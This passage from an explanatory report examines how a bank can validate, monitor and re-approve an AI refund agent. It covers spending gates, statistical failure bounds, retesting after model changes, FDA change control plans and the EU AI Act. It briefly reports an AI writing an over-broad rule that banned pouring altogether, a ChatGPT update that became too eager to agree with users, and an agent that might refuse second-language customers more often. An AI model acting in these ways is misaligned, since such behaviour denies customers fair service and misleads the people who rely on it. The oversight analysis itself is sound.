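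The research gives this objection some support. *Sapien* offers a far more precise policy language than a list of permitted tools, but the paper acknowledges that some judgements "resist exact specification", such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully. Attempts to turn vague requirements into exact rules can also go wrong. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to write a rule against pouring liquids unsafely, the rule banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

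Even experts may disagree about what a legal rule requires. Kahani and colleagues used a separate language model to judge the violations in their tests from the text of the GDPR. Its judgments matched their program's in every deletion case but in only 71% of consent cases, partly because it is unclear when a customer support message needs consent. A gate has to apply one interpretation every time, so an error in it will affect every customer in the same position.

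A bank can divide a broad rule into parts and check some of them. For example, software can check whether an agent applied the current fee table and gave the same refund to customers who met the same conditions, both of which are surely part of fair treatment. A failed check is good evidence that the agent was unfair, though these checks can't prove that it was fair.

Some unfairness shows only across many decisions. For example, the agent might refuse requests more often when customers write in a second language. If the bank found this by comparing similar requests, it could require approval for every refusal in that group until it found the cause. That would protect later customers but not those the agent had already refused.

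Cheng and colleagues propose a framework, which they haven't tested, that combines fixed rules with a second language model to assess ambiguous cases. For example, the second model could judge whether each refusal might mislead the customer. It might catch errors that no fixed rule could, but a customer's wording could mislead it too, so it doesn't provide the same protection as a limit in the payment software. The bank could reduce this risk by letting the second model hold a reply or payment but never approve one that the fixed rules had blocked.

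The objection is therefore right about what a gate can prove, but a gate is still useful. It can't determine whether a refund is fair, but it can keep an unfair or mistaken one from costing more than 50 dollars before a person reviews it. It offers much less protection against a wrongful refusal, because a refusal moves no money and so never reaches a spending limit. To catch wrongful refusals, the bank depends on comparing decisions across customers and giving each customer an easy way to ask an employee to look again.

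## When a changed system needs new approval

The 50-dollar limit in the bank's payment software still works if the language model behind the refund agent changes. The bank's evidence that the agent follows the fee table may no longer apply, because it comes from tests of one system in one setting, and the system or the setting can change after approval. An authority approves a medical device, but no authority licenses the refund agent. The bank therefore approves the agent internally, and an examiner can later ask why that approval still applied.

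### What can change

| Change | Example | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the language model | The tests describe a system that no longer runs |
| Instructions or tools | The bank tells the agent to keep its replies short, or lets it look up card fees | The same model may behave differently, and a new tool allows new mistakes |
| Data | The bank issues a new fee table | The right answers to some test cases are now different |
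| Users | The bank takes over a rival whose customers use other names for the same fees | The tests include few requests like theirs |

A bank can require a signature before anyone edits the agent's instructions, but its customers may start asking for different things without any decision by the bank. The drug company's deviation classifier failed in this way, even though both sites used the same model.

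### The rule of three

Suppose the bank tested the agent on 1,000 past requests and found no failures. This doesn't prove that the agent never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no failures in 1,000 test cases, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate. An agent that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. At 3,000 chats a day, a 0.3% failure rate would still mean about nine wrong decisions daily.

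The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the requests the agent will receive. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of requests from existing customers but on 4% of those from the rival bank's customers. If the rival bank's customers send a fifth of all requests, the overall failure rate is 0.88%, nearly three times the bound, even though nobody has changed the system.

If the provider replaces the model, the bound no longer follows. The new model may well be better, but the 1,000 tests were run on the old one.

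### What partial retesting can restore

If the changed system passes 100 of the old cases without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%, ten times the original 0.3%. Passing all 1,000 restores the original bound, but only if nobody has adjusted the new model or its instructions to pass those particular cases. PIC/S guards against this in draft Annex 22 by telling drug companies to record which data they used for testing, when and how many times.

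The bank can also compare the two models directly. The new model can make a wrong decision only where the old one does too or where the two disagree. If d is the rate at which they disagree, then

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

If the models reach the same decision on 10,000 fresh requests, their disagreement rate d is below about 0.03%, so the new model's failure rate is below about 0.33%. The bounds on d and on the old model's failure rate each hold with 95% confidence, so the 0.33% bound holds with at least 90%. This takes much less work than a full test because nobody has to work out the right answer to each request. In practice the models will disagree on some requests, since even a single model doesn't always repeat its own decisions, and staff will have to judge those cases.

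Sometimes the bank needs to test only one component. If it replaces the document search tool and the new one returns identical text for all 1,000 requests, the model receives the same inputs, so the old results still apply.

A retest finds only the faults it tests for. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had become too eager to agree with users. The company later acknowledged that its checks before release had not specifically tested for this.

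### Freezing the system

Draft Annex 22 allows only static models in critical drug manufacturing, which rules out models that learn during use. A company may still replace a static model, but it must assess any change to the model, the software around it or the manufacturing process, including changes to the physical objects the model inspects. It must fully justify any decision not to retest, and it must be able to detect unauthorised changes.

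The argument for freezing a model is that evidence about a version still applies to it later, so the company has to monitor only the conditions of use. An adaptive model keeps learning as people use it, so a company could test one version on Monday and be relying on a different one by Friday.

The main objection to freezing a model is that the conditions in which it is used keep changing. Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017) built several models to predict kidney injury from one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overstated the risk. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms.

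A frozen system also keeps its known faults. The refund agent's account search skips closed accounts, and a bank that needed a full new approval for every repair might leave that fault unfixed for months.

The draft partly addresses both points. Companies must monitor the model's performance as well as its inputs, for example in case the lighting deteriorates. A frozen model can therefore still be maintained, and the main drawback is the delay before each repair. That delay is reasonable on a production line, where the company controls most of the model's inputs, but much harder to justify for a chat agent, because customers can write anything.

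While reviewing the draft, EMA has asked experts how companies could validate adaptive models and how safeguards could stay effective as a model changes.

### Approving changes in advance

US law offers makers of medical devices another option. Since December 2022 it has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission, even though each would ordinarily need one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, describes three parts:

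- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and the performance it expects from them.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control those risks.

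A maker can document an update to its device and go ahead if the plan lists the change and the update followed the protocol. If the change is listed but the new version misses a pass mark, the maker will probably need a new submission. Releasing that version anyway would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seek to have it seized. A maker that has a plan does not have to use it.

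One authorised example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers have since updated the model under the plan, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for any subgroup they checked.

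Keeping the original targets helps prevent small losses from accumulating across updates. If each update were tested only against the previous version and could lose two percentage points of sensitivity, five updates in a row could pass and leave the device ten points worse. US law guards against a similar accumulation across products. When another company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one with a plan, it must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

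Few devices have had such plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

Predetermined change control plans are useful because makers can often foresee which improvements they will want. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* makes a weaker argument, that one-time validation is inadequate because AI models evolve as they meet new data. That is true of models that keep learning, but many models change only when someone retrains them, and the FDA's guidance covers both kinds. The plans stop being useful when makers can't foresee the changes. A hospital software company can plan to retrain its own model on scans from a new brand of scanner, but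 a bank can't describe in any detail a model that its provider hasn't built yet, although it can set the tests that any replacement would have to pass.

### Monitoring and reassessing

American bank supervisors leave it to banks to monitor their systems and review them again when something important changes. They don't require models to stay frozen, and they don't approve changes in advance. They don't always set a schedule for reviews. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

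According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises in its November framework that validating an agent once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when updates, new prompts or outside companies change its behaviour. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests a bank may document a system's purpose again after a "material change". It adds that a system approved for internal research may warrant another review before customers use it.

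Of the three approaches, only monitoring can catch a change nobody planned, such as a new mix of customers, but it catches the change only after it has happened. If the refund agent's failure rate rose to 1%, the monthly check of 300 random decisions would probably find at least one error. By then, at 3,000 chats a day, the agent would have made about 900 wrong decisions. The definition of a "material" change also matters. If a bank counts only a new model as material, a one-line edit to the agent's instructions would not trigger a new approval, even if it did more harm than a new model would.

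### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on sale or into use. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications, so the rule resembles the FDA's plans.

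For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A substantial modification therefore requires new tests and paperwork, but usually not an authority's approval.

The Act also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect generally don't have to meet those duties until their design changes significantly. A lender could keep an outdated credit model partly to avoid the cost of complying.

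### Changes made by an outside provider

These approaches assume that the bank knows about a change. But PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* points out that a supplier can switch the underlying model or add AI features under a contract signed before those features existed. The effect on performance can be large. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. A company whose software requested "gpt-4" without specifying a version would have moved from one to the other automatically.

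The law firm Polsinelli, as reported by PYMNTS, recommends contracts that require suppliers to give notice of material changes. Notice helps only if the bank has time to run its tests, so the contract should state how many days in advance it must be given. The contract should also define "material" from the bank's point of view, since a supplier may consider a new safety filter routine even if it makes the agent refuse more customers.

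A pinned version is a stronger protection. The bank's software requests one exact version of the model and keeps getting it until the bank decides to switch. This freezes the model but not the provider's hardware or filters, so the bank still needs a way to notice unannounced changes. It could rerun 50 randomly chosen test cases every day. If an unannounced change raised the failure rate to 2%, the bank would have a 64% chance of seeing a failure on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

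Pinning a model version only postpones the problem, because providers eventually retire old versions. The bank should compare the old and new models while both are still available. If the replacement fails and the old version is gone, the bank will have to use its fallback program. A bank that runs a model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, but must find and fix any faults itself.

### Changes to the refund agent

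The bank can sort changes by what its existing evidence depended on. If the evidence didn't depend on the thing that changed, the bank only needs to record the change. If the agent's task and authority stay the same but its decisions might change, the bank should retest it. If the agent gets a new task, more authority or a kind of customer outside its contract, the bank needs a new approval, because someone has to decide again whether the risk is acceptable.

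| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New colours in the chat window | No action | The agent's inputs, tools and permissions stay the same |
| Limit for unsupervised refunds cut from 50 to 40 dollars | No action on the agent | The payment software enforces the lower limit, though employees will have more refunds to approve |
| New fee table with the same kinds of rules | Retest | Staff must correct the expected answers and check that the search returns the new table |
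| Reworded system instructions | Retest | A small change in wording can affect any decision, so the bank should rerun all the cases |
| Account search repaired to report closed accounts | Retest the search and cases with matching names | The repair affects which accounts the agent finds |
| New model from the provider | Full retest against the original pass marks, and comparison with the old model | The 0.3% bound applied only to the old model |
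| English-speaking customers from the rival bank | Retest on a sample of their requests before they use the agent | They fit the contract, but the old tests included few requests like theirs |
| Refunds of card fees | New approval | The bank has no evidence about this task |
| Chats in Portuguese | New approval | The contract assumes English |
| Unsupervised limit raised from 50 to 500 dollars | New approval | The error rate may be the same, but one mistake can cost ten times as much |
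| Decisions about who can have an overdraft | New approval, and probably a conformity assessment in the EU | The new purpose is likely to make the system high-risk |
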